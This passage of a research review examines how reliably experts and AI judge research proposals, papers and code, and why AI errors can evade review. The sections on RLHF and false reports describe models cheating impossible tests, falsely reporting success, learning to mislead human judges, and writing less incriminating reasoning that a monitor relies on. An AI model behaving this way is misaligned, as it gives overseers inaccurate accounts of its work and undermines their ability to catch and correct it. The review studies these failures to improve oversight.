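Random guessing would give 50%. The team emphasises an improvement from 53% to 68%, which combines discussion with a filter for strong confidence. Without the filter, discussion did not raise agreement. It does seem to have helped among confident researchers, and averaging their first scores with their partners' gave only 57%. But the 68% is based on 65 comparisons, so some of the increase may be luck.

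The selection process had already removed most of the weaker proposals, so the remaining ones may have been too similar in quality to separate easily. Low agreement here therefore doesn't prove that experts can't tell good proposals from bad ones.

For the final benchmark, the team kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. The proposals in a pair could come from different questions, and no proposal could appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs. The team treated the confident researcher's preference as the correct answer, and other researchers agreed with it 77% of the time.

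That 77% depends on which pairs are counted and how they were scored. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team compared a score for each from people outside the original discussion. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Without the four proposals that appear most often, it was about 70%. One researcher supplied roughly 40% of the correct answers. The 77% measures how often researchers agree with one another, though the team calls it an estimate of expert accuracy.

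The best of the 19 AI models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answer on 60% of pairs, and the team could not distinguish the others from guessing. Part of the problem was that when both proposals answered the same question, the models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although their instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs from different questions but only 31% of pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised the same-question figure to 47%, but both same-question figures are very uncertain because there were only 18 such pairs.

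### What happens to the contested cases

The filters removed close calls and uncertain verdicts, where most of the disagreement was. They did not remove disagreement directly, and on 16 of the 92 pairs the outside researchers still mostly preferred the other proposal. The comparison after discussion covered 285 preferences between proposals on the same question. Of these, 58 came with strong confidence, and 18 of those 58 also had a gap of two points or more.

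Suppose a research group compares 100 pairs of possible projects, and nearly everyone agrees on which project is better in 20 of them. A judge who gets all 20 right may do no better than chance on the other 80. In some of those 80, the projects are about equally good, so the choice doesn't matter. In others, one project would turn out far better, but experts disagree because nobody yet knows which. A good judge would be most useful in these cases, but a benchmark built from confident preferences leaves most of them out.

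The reasons for disagreement suggest that many contested cases do have better and worse answers. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
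| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More careful reading can correct a misreading, a literature search can settle whether someone has done the work before, and running the project may settle whether a technique works. Only disputes about what matters most look like differences of taste that no evidence would resolve.

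Experts can also be wrong when they agree confidently. The ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. If they share a mistaken idea of which safety problems matter, a model will score lower on the benchmark for disagreeing with them. Only later results could reveal such a mistake, and Baig and colleagues have none, because the benchmark scores preferences between proposals the model had just written.

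### What authors make of AI ideas based on their own papers

The author of a paper should be well placed to judge what to do next. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the central puzzle and background of recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but not the authors' own hypotheses. The models proposed hypotheses, and each author rated five of them on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing the author was to pursue them. After removing careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

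Authors were most willing to pursue hypotheses they thought were probably true. In the statistical model, probability had a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Authors also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated these as more feasible and probable but less novel.

This caution may be sensible, since it was strongest in biology and medicine, where a failed experiment can be expensive. It may also lead to false rejections, because an unfamiliar idea that would have worked looks improbable until someone tries it. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the survey can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the authors' estimates of what is probably true were accurate.

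Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, though they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or likely to be true. They may already have had enough projects, or they may have disliked the source, since all the participants knew that AI had written the hypotheses. A research group that relies on its most senior member to pick projects could therefore lose some good ideas, regardless of how that person rates their quality.

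Bao and colleagues also measured agreement on finished papers, using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Given two papers at the same conference, independent reviewers preferred the same one 61% of the time. Reviewers of the safety proposals agreed less often before discussion, 53% of the time, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that proposals are generally harder to judge.

### Reading a paper without its code and data

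The judges discussed so far saw only a text. Conference reviewers often have little else, and some faults can't be seen in the text. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents write 117 computer-science papers and kept all the code and logs. An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave the best agent's work an average score of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, averaged 5.42.

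Other AI reviewers, which could also open the code and logs, gave scores 0.4 to 0.9 points lower than the reviewer that saw only the papers. This is weak evidence that access improves reviews, because the two kinds of reviewer had different designs and instructions. The paper-only reviewer was poor at telling accepted ICLR submissions from rejected ones. It scored the accepted papers just 0.25 points higher, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers.

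The human inspection is more informative. Two team members examined each paper, its code and its logs, and judged none of the 117 good enough for a leading conference.

| Share of papers with each fault | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings differ from the code and logs | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
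| Too few experiments to support the claims | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan or the paper | 21% | 18% | 33% |

A careful reader could find some of these faults from the paper alone, by looking up the references, for example. It is also usually clear when an experiment used only one small dataset. But if a paper reports 84% where the log file has 71%, the text may show no sign of the error. In some papers, the agent reported results for comparison methods that it never ran. A reviewer without the files has to trust the author about such results. Agents also differ widely, so a reviewer's experience with one is a poor guide to another.

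Zhang and colleagues did not ask people to review the papers without the files, so they do not know how much human reviewers would have missed. They also focused on faults they could verify against the files. That kind of check would not reveal the comparison missing from the engineer's honesty paper, because nobody ran that experiment and the files would contain no record of it.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

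A calculation in theoretical physics can have a definite answer, so an expert's solution ought to be a good standard for judging an AI's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The AI agents had to give answers, usually numbers, that were easy to check but hard to guess, and the researchers compared these with the specialists' answers.

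OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with internet access, solved 49 of the 50. Its score at first seemed lower because several more of its answers differed from the specialists'. The team went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case where they corrected a solution, Astra's answer was right. The paper does not give the number of corrections.

As AI improves, experts will be wrong in a larger share of their disagreements with it. Suppose experts are wrong on 6% of problems and the AI on 2%, and they are never wrong on the same problem. They will disagree on 80 of 1,000 problems, and the experts will be wrong on 60 of those. A grader who always trusts the experts will put the AI's error rate at 8%, four times the true figure.

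When a specialist and the AI disagreed, the physicists had a reason to check the answer again. If both had made the same mistake, it would have gone unnoticed. This could have happened, since some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The score of 49 out of 50 therefore counts matches with a corrected answer key that may still contain errors.

The errors could be found because both sides could recheck the calculation. Chandra and colleagues also have the impression, which they say they cannot quantify, that AI agents lack physicists' taste in problems and dwell on details that people would find uninteresting. Rechecking a calculation can't settle a question of taste. Experienced safety researchers disagreed about half the time when they first compared proposals, so physicists might also disagree about whether an AI's choice of problem is dull.

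## How often does code review catch the faults that matter?

A code reviewer usually starts from a title, a short description and the diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes. She reads the diff, opens other files if she needs them, then comments or approves. The diff for the engineer's data-splitting routine shows how the code removes duplicates, but she would have to open the group's data files to find out that they contain stray spaces.

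*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that reviewers do worse on large changes and on changes that mix several purposes, and that they struggle with faults that depend on code elsewhere. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, a study of code review at the Swedish company WirelessCar, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) found that two of the main problems were frequent switching between tasks and missing background information.

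### Planted faults, with and without an AI review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, to review small programs containing planted faults. The 12 programs contained 48 faults, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to errors in logic. The developers wrote 72 reviews: a third without help, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a list of every planted fault, which the researchers presented as an AI review.

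| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | List of every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Unaided developers found about half the faults, compared with about 30% of major errors in the *BMJ* test. The conditions were favourable, since no program was longer than 528 lines or needed specialist knowledge. Most of the faults concerned structure or documentation, so the 50% does not measure how often reviewers catch serious bugs in a large system.

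GPT-4's reviews already listed 42% of the planted faults on average. The developers kept most of its comments and found few other planted faults themselves, because they mostly looked where GPT-4 had pointed. The extra issues GPT-4 raised were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated them 1.6 on average on a severity scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted faults. GPT-4 also missed some serious faults, including a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

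The experiment was too small to show that GPT-4 made no difference. If reviewers catch 50% of faults unaided, its statistical model allows for a catch rate between about 33% and 66% with GPT-4's help. Today's models would also write better reviews. But the AI reviews saved no time, even when they listed every planted fault, because the developers still had to check each comment against the code. Confirming a bug may be easier than finding one, as Leike argues, but that didn't shorten the whole review here.

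Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own comments. This should make the reviewer's mistakes more independent of the AI's, but developers may not like it. The developers at WirelessCar generally preferred a tool that opened with an AI review to one that waited for questions, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

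*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), unlike the study by Tufano and colleagues, tested code written by AI. In it, 917 students worked with AI-written code containing both natural and planted bugs. About 90% of their 2,636 sessions ended successfully, but this figure doesn't measure how many bugs they noticed, and most planted bugs were small local slips, which may be easier to catch. In *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found syntax errors in AI code easy to diagnose but had more difficulty with misunderstood requirements, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases.

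*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still called for controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) among people reviewing AI-written changes. Until someone runs them, the closest thing to a catch rate for professionals is the 50% from small programs written by people.

### Tracing real bugs to the change that introduced them

CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses real bugs instead of planted ones. Half of its open-source tasks contain a bug that a reviewer caught before the change was merged. To find these bugs, the team collected review comments from popular projects, kept those that had led to a fix, and used an AI model to discard comments about style, naming and other non-bug issues.

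The other half contain bugs that people found only after merging. For these, the team worked backwards:

1. They started with a change that fixed a reported bug.
2. They listed the lines that the fix had deleted or altered.
3. They used the project's history to find which earlier change had last touched each line, and blamed the change responsible for most of them.
4. An AI model checked whether the blamed lines had really introduced the bug, since the earlier change might only have reorganised the code.

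The fourth step cut 1,168 candidates to 736, and removing poorly described bugs left 689. The final benchmark has 500 tasks of each kind, from 98 projects. The team inspected a sample of 40 bugs and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the available material. They built another 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company.

For each task, an AI agent gets the proposed code change, its description and a copy of the project from that time. It has no internet access and does not know that the change contains a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three AI models vote on whether any finding matches the known bug. The main score, recall within the top five, is the share of tasks in which one of the first five findings matches.

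| Recall within the top five findings | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs that people found before merging | 59.1% | 79.6% |
| Bugs that people found only after merging | 36.4% | 64.2% |
| All open-source tasks | 47.7% | 71.9% |

Progress has been fast. A year earlier, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that GitHub's AI reviewer often missed critical security flaws and mostly commented on minor issues such as style and typos.

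All of these bugs got past whoever approved the changes. Given the same changes, the agent put 64.2% of the bugs among its first five findings, and its reviews averaged about $3 and ten minutes. So most of the bugs were detectable when the changes were approved, and the people involved probably lacked the time, attention or skill to find them.

Some caution is needed because a few of those changes may have had no real human review. The team also favoured bugs that were easy to trace to one change, and the models may have seen the later fixes to these public projects during training. The agent listed six or seven findings per review, and somebody would have had to pick out the real bug. CRBugBench doesn't score the other findings, and every task contains a bug, so it can't measure the rate of false rejection.

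Recall fell by up to 25.5% on the private code, which the models could not have trained on. Only 22.8% of the bugs in this code were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. Yang and colleagues calculate that this difference explains about a fifth of the drop in recall.

Across the models, agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. In one open-source task, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a comment and the change's description both said it was correct. AI reviewers can also miss bugs because they lack specialist knowledge. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a planted bug used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. In all five runs, the AI reviewer complained about something else and declared the code correct.

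### The bugs that nobody has reported

Yang and colleagues write that people alone catch 50% of the bugs in the benchmark, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. The 50% comes from including equal numbers of the two kinds of bug. The team reports finding nearly equal numbers of each while building the benchmark, but that ratio depends on their filters and excludes bugs that nobody has reported.

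Suppose a project's changes contain 1,000 bugs. Reviewers catch 300 before merging, users report another 300 later, and 400 stay hidden. On a benchmark built from the 600 known bugs, the reviewers' catch rate would be 50%, although they caught only 30% of all the bugs. The benchmark would probably overstate the agent's catch rate too. If the agent catches 79.6% of the bugs reviewers caught, 64.2% of those users reported and 40% of the hidden ones, its true catch rate is 59%, but its benchmark score would be 71.9%.

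The 40% is invented, but there is reason to expect a lower rate on hidden bugs, because the agent did worse on the bugs that people had missed. On the benchmark's even split, the correlation between the agent's misses and people's is about 0.17, well below the average of 0.39 that Kohli found between AI models on a different task. This suggests that an AI reviewer is a useful second check on a human one. The correlation could be higher if the hidden bugs were counted, since by definition people have missed all of those.

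Unreported bugs also make it harder to compare what people and agents are good at. Yang and colleagues find that people do relatively better on maintainability and relatively worse on severe bugs. But a severe bug that reviewers miss is likely to cause trouble and get reported, while a minor one may never be reported. If so, many of the minor bugs that people miss are missing from the data, which makes people look better at minor bugs and worse at severe ones than they are.

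### Plausible but wrong patches

A reviewer also has to decide whether a fault is serious enough to reject the change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in November on 90 patches (proposed fixes) that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 passed a benchmark's original tests, but by the study's final labels, 35 were correct and 55 were wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering.

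| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues estimate that one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong. At that rate, about 9% of the patches that Opus accepts at high effort would be wrong. When Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews, it never changed its verdict.

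At high effort, Opus named the defect in 36 wrong patches, but it rejected only 22 of them and accepted the other 14. CRBugBench would count all 36, which gives 65%, but Opus both named the defect and rejected the patch for only 40% of the wrong patches. A high score for finding bugs may therefore be a poor measure of how well an AI reviewer would do if it made the final decision.

Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The report clearly required that behaviour for only six patches, and Opus accepted just one of those at medium or high effort. That is encouraging, but six patches are far too few to give a reliable rate. No human reviewers took part, so these results don't show whether a maintainer would have merged the disputed patches.

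Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, made the judgement about those 32 patches, and no person validated it. AI also wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper, although the researchers reviewed the results and each checked the labels of 30 patches. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that uses AI review to decide whether code may go ahead, and Zhang is also a member. The suggestion that many of the errors were defensible most needs an independent check because, unlike the main finding that no setting is a strong safeguard, it does not conflict with that commercial interest.

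### More code for each reviewer

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

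The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying those shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture in absolute numbers:

| For every 100 changes at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
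| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing in total, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewed much of what people did not, and the share of changes it reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and bug fixes did not become more likely to follow soon after AI-written changes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The lost human reviews may have caught little, AI reviewers may have made up for them, or the extra faults may not have come to light yet. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss many defects and do not assess maintainability.

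Public projects show a similar decline in written comments. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The share of those other changes that a human reviewed stayed at about 80%, so checking only whether a review took place would have shown almost none of this decline.

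Bodkin and colleagues treat the drop in comments as a sign of reduced attention. That is probably part of the reason, because regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had fewer faults, or if an AI reviewer had already raised the obvious points.

Evidence on reviewing time is harder to interpret. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after allowing for size and author. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that agent-written changes in public projects merged several times faster than human-written ones. Both figures measure elapsed time, which can include long periods when nobody is reading the change, so they don't measure how long reviewers spent on it.

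Agarwal and colleagues also found the opposite trend to the one at He and colleagues' company. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written changes had no human review, but by early 2026 that share had fallen towards the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. However, whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on how the researchers count the developer who set the agent to work. If the engineer asked for the data-splitting routine herself, her approval counts as an independent review under one rule and as an author approving her own work under the other.

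## Why can errors in AI work be harder to see than human errors?

Review changes which errors remain as well as how many. Suppose an AI agent submits 100 flawed pieces of work, 50 with obvious faults and 50 with hidden ones. If reviewers catch 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, they miss 50 pieces, 45 of which have hidden faults.

| | Before review | After one review | After two reviews |
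|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden faults | 50 | 45 | 40.5 |
| All flawed work | 100 | 50 | 41 |
| Share with hidden faults | 50% | 90% | 99% |

Suppose 100 pieces of work are flawed, half with obvious faults and half with hidden ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious faults but only 10% of the hidden ones. After one review, 50 flawed pieces remain, and 45 of them have hidden faults. A hidden fault is nine times as likely to get through as an obvious one, so each review multiplies the ratio of hidden to obvious faults by nine. A second, equally skilled reviewer catches only 9 of the remaining 50. She may conclude that the work is nearly clean, when she found so few faults because the first reviewer had already removed most of the obvious ones.

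The same happens to human work, but AI work can go through far more rounds of selection because an agent can replace a rejected piece within minutes. If the new attempts are flawed in the same proportions, and the agent keeps trying until reviewers have approved all 100 pieces, 90 of them will have hidden faults.

### Training on approval

Many developers build a similar selection into the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Training then makes outputs with high predicted ratings more common. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left after such training will mostly be ones people do not notice.

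Suppose half of a model's work is sound, a quarter has obvious faults and a quarter has hidden ones. Reviewers approve 90% of both the sound work and the work with hidden faults, but only 10% of the work with obvious faults. After each round of training, the model produces each kind of work in proportion to the approvals that kind earned.

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
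|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work | 50% | 64% | 66% |
| Work with obvious faults | 25% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Work with hidden faults | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| Work that reviewers approve | 70% | 87% | 90% |
| Share of flawed work that reviewers catch | 50% | 18% | 11% |

Training improves the work at first, but soon stops helping. Reviewers approve work with hidden faults as often as sound work, so training on their ratings does not favor sound work.

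The outcome is worse if a fault makes the work look better, as when a data-splitting routine leaks test records into the training data and raises the scores. If reviewers approved 95% of the work with hidden faults and only 80% of the sound work, work with hidden faults would be as common as sound work after four rounds. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

### An experiment on two small models

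In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two small models, now several generations old. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

The team recruited 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The team took the correct verdicts on the answers from readers who had no time limit, and those on the programs from the programming benchmark's own tests, about 34 per problem.

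The team trained the reading model with one of two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on general ratings of chatbots. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

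| | Reading, reward from similar verdicts | Reading, reward from chatbot ratings | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Human verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

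In the worst case, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The programming result is statistically weaker, with only ten reviewers and a *p*-value of 0.049.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But its wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed the student's tests and the earlier program failed them, even though the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, which made faults harder to find by reading. In the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing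 and its arguments contradicted themselves less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the experiment's code and attribute much of the result to serious bugs. During training, the reading model received only about the first tenth of a typical passage, usually too little to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward only how an argument sounded. When they repeated the training with full passages and a newer model, correctness rose along with the reward.

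The original team replied that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that withholding the passage imitated people who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study or the programming experiment, although about 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short. They also changed more than the length of the passages, including the model. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, correctness was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose.

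The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people. The experiment is better evidence about the narrower case where whoever sets the reward can't see whether the work is right. In that case, the reading model could improve its score only by sounding better, and people did accept more of its wrong answers. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, and those models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. Whether a model learns to be right or to look right may therefore depend mostly on what the people or programs rewarding it can check, so the main worry is tasks that are hard to supervise.

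### False reports of finished work

An agent can hide an error by reporting unfinished work as finished. A code reviewer reads the agent's description before the code, and if the agent wrote that all the tests pass, she may not run them herself.

Developers test for this with impossible coding tasks, where the only correct report is that the agent could not do the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. According to these, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of such tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, up from 7% for its predecessor.

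An instruction not to cheat helps, but not enough. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's findings, it lowered Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 37.5% to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 45% to 37.5%. (Either Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had the same 45% rate without the instruction, or one of the two sources has the wrong model.)

The rate of false success reports on impossible tasks is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary work. If 5% of the tasks people assign are impossible as stated, a model that falsely reports success on 29% of those makes about 15 false reports per 1,000 tasks, scattered among hundreds of true ones that read much the same.

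Newer models do better on most of these measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that counts misleading final messages after coding tasks, such as false claims that the model completed an action or ran a check. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times Astra's. When a search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so these ratios don't measure how often either model misleads people in normal use.

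Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 likewise reports fewer false claims of completion than earlier models. However, this model was more willing than recent Claude models to say something it knew was false when it was instructed to and the harm seemed low. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, quotes an even larger improvement from the card for Claude Fable 5, which wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

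OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff with both models. An AI monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, such as overstating success or confidence, in 19.5% of Sol's runs and 13.6% of Astra's. Serious misbehaviour fell from 73 runs to 34. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites an earlier count that found Sol did something users would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks. OpenAI's examples of such behaviour included making up research results.

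Some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects, because the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in tasks where neither model showed such signs, so awareness of the test does not seem to explain the improvement.

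A model's awareness that it is being tested is still a reason for caution about low rates. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. In 43% of the transcripts from one safety audit, signs inside the model linked this awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

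### Trusting the machine too readily

The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment checked as hard as before but missed more errors. People may also check less because a machine did the work, a tendency known as automation bias. They may accept the machine's wrong answer over their own better judgement, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

There is little direct evidence of automation bias among people reviewing AI-written research and code. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 review of automation bias from a medical informatics journal, which predates today's language models. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers mostly looked at the places GPT-4 had flagged, which is consistent with automation bias. But they were using an AI review of human-written code, and the experiment had no comparison group that was told the same comments came from a colleague. Without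 one, we can't separate trust in machines from the ordinary effect of reading someone else's review first.

Some people may instead be biased against AI work. In Bao and colleagues' survey, highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue AI hypotheses. If experts also discount AI work when they review it, they may reject good work rather than accept bad work.

Hidden errors could make people trust AI too much even if they have no bias towards machines. In the training example above, about 34 of every 100 pieces are flawed after two rounds, but reviewers find the fault in only about four. A reviewer who judges the model by the faults she has found would estimate its error rate at about 4%, and might sensibly decide to spend less time on each piece. She would then catch even fewer faults, and the model would look even more reliable.

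### Mistakes unlike human ones

Reviewers learn where to look for errors from the mistakes people make, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make different ones. An agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour under the file name "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to check file names. Researchers have found that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test's purpose could also leak in ways no person would notice.

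The ability to recognise authors has been observed, but the file name is a hypothetical example. Bowkis and colleagues do not cite any measurement of how often reviewers miss errors because the errors are unlike human ones. Some unusual errors, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist, are easy to see because no careful person would make them. Others are hard to find only the first time. Once somebody has discovered the problem with file names, a program can check them all quickly.

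### More work than people can read

The growth in volume is well documented. At the company He and colleagues studied, for example, each reviewer's load doubled. Bowkis and colleagues predict that people under such pressure will miss more errors in the work they do review. This seems likely, but the company's data did not show a clear fall in quality.

Time pressure should hurt the detection of hidden faults most. Suppose it takes five minutes to find an obvious fault and an hour to find a hidden one. A reviewer whose time per change falls from an hour to 30 minutes still catches the obvious faults but none of the hidden ones. If she judges her work by how many faults she finds, she may barely notice the difference, because most of the faults she used to find were obvious.

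### Arguments people cannot follow

So far, there is more evidence of AI work that is hard to read than of work that people could never understand. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programs were so tangled that the students had to rely on tests instead of reading them. DeMillo and Lipton similarly complained that OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts were hard to read. More time or a better write-up would help in both cases.

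Bowkis and colleagues expect that as agents take over more of the research, safety assessments will look much like human ones at first and then drift towards concepts and structures that people do not know. They give no example of this happening already. If the drift is gradual, reviewers may find it hard to tell when they stopped following the argument and began to approve documents because earlier ones had turned out well.

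Agents may also start to define the measures by which people judge research. At present, people usually choose the measure and agents try to improve the score. If an agent proposes the measure and it has a flaw nobody notices, every later study that uses it will have the same flaw. (How to combine many studies that share an assumption is a separate problem.)

### Why AI errors might be easier to find

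Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and that models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. Many of the faults that Zhang and colleagues found in AI-written papers were also easy to confirm, such as fake references and numbers that differed from the log files. But errors that are hard to find are less likely to be reported, so a long list of easy ones is little evidence about how many others remain.

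A stronger argument is that AI agents can leave a complete record of their work. Human authors seldom hand over every failed run and version of their code, and they get tired of answering questions. An agent can save all of this and rerun an experiment on request. A false report that the tests passed is easy to expose, because a program can run the tests again. Records and reruns help much less when a comparison is missing, as in the engineer's paper on honesty.

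Developers can also train models to explain their work better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer than earlier ones. A clear explanation helps a reviewer if it describes what the model actually did. But in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reading model had to explain every answer, and its explanations for wrong answers were more persuasive after training. Explanations help only if training rewards the ones that lead people to the correct verdict, which requires someone to know that verdict.

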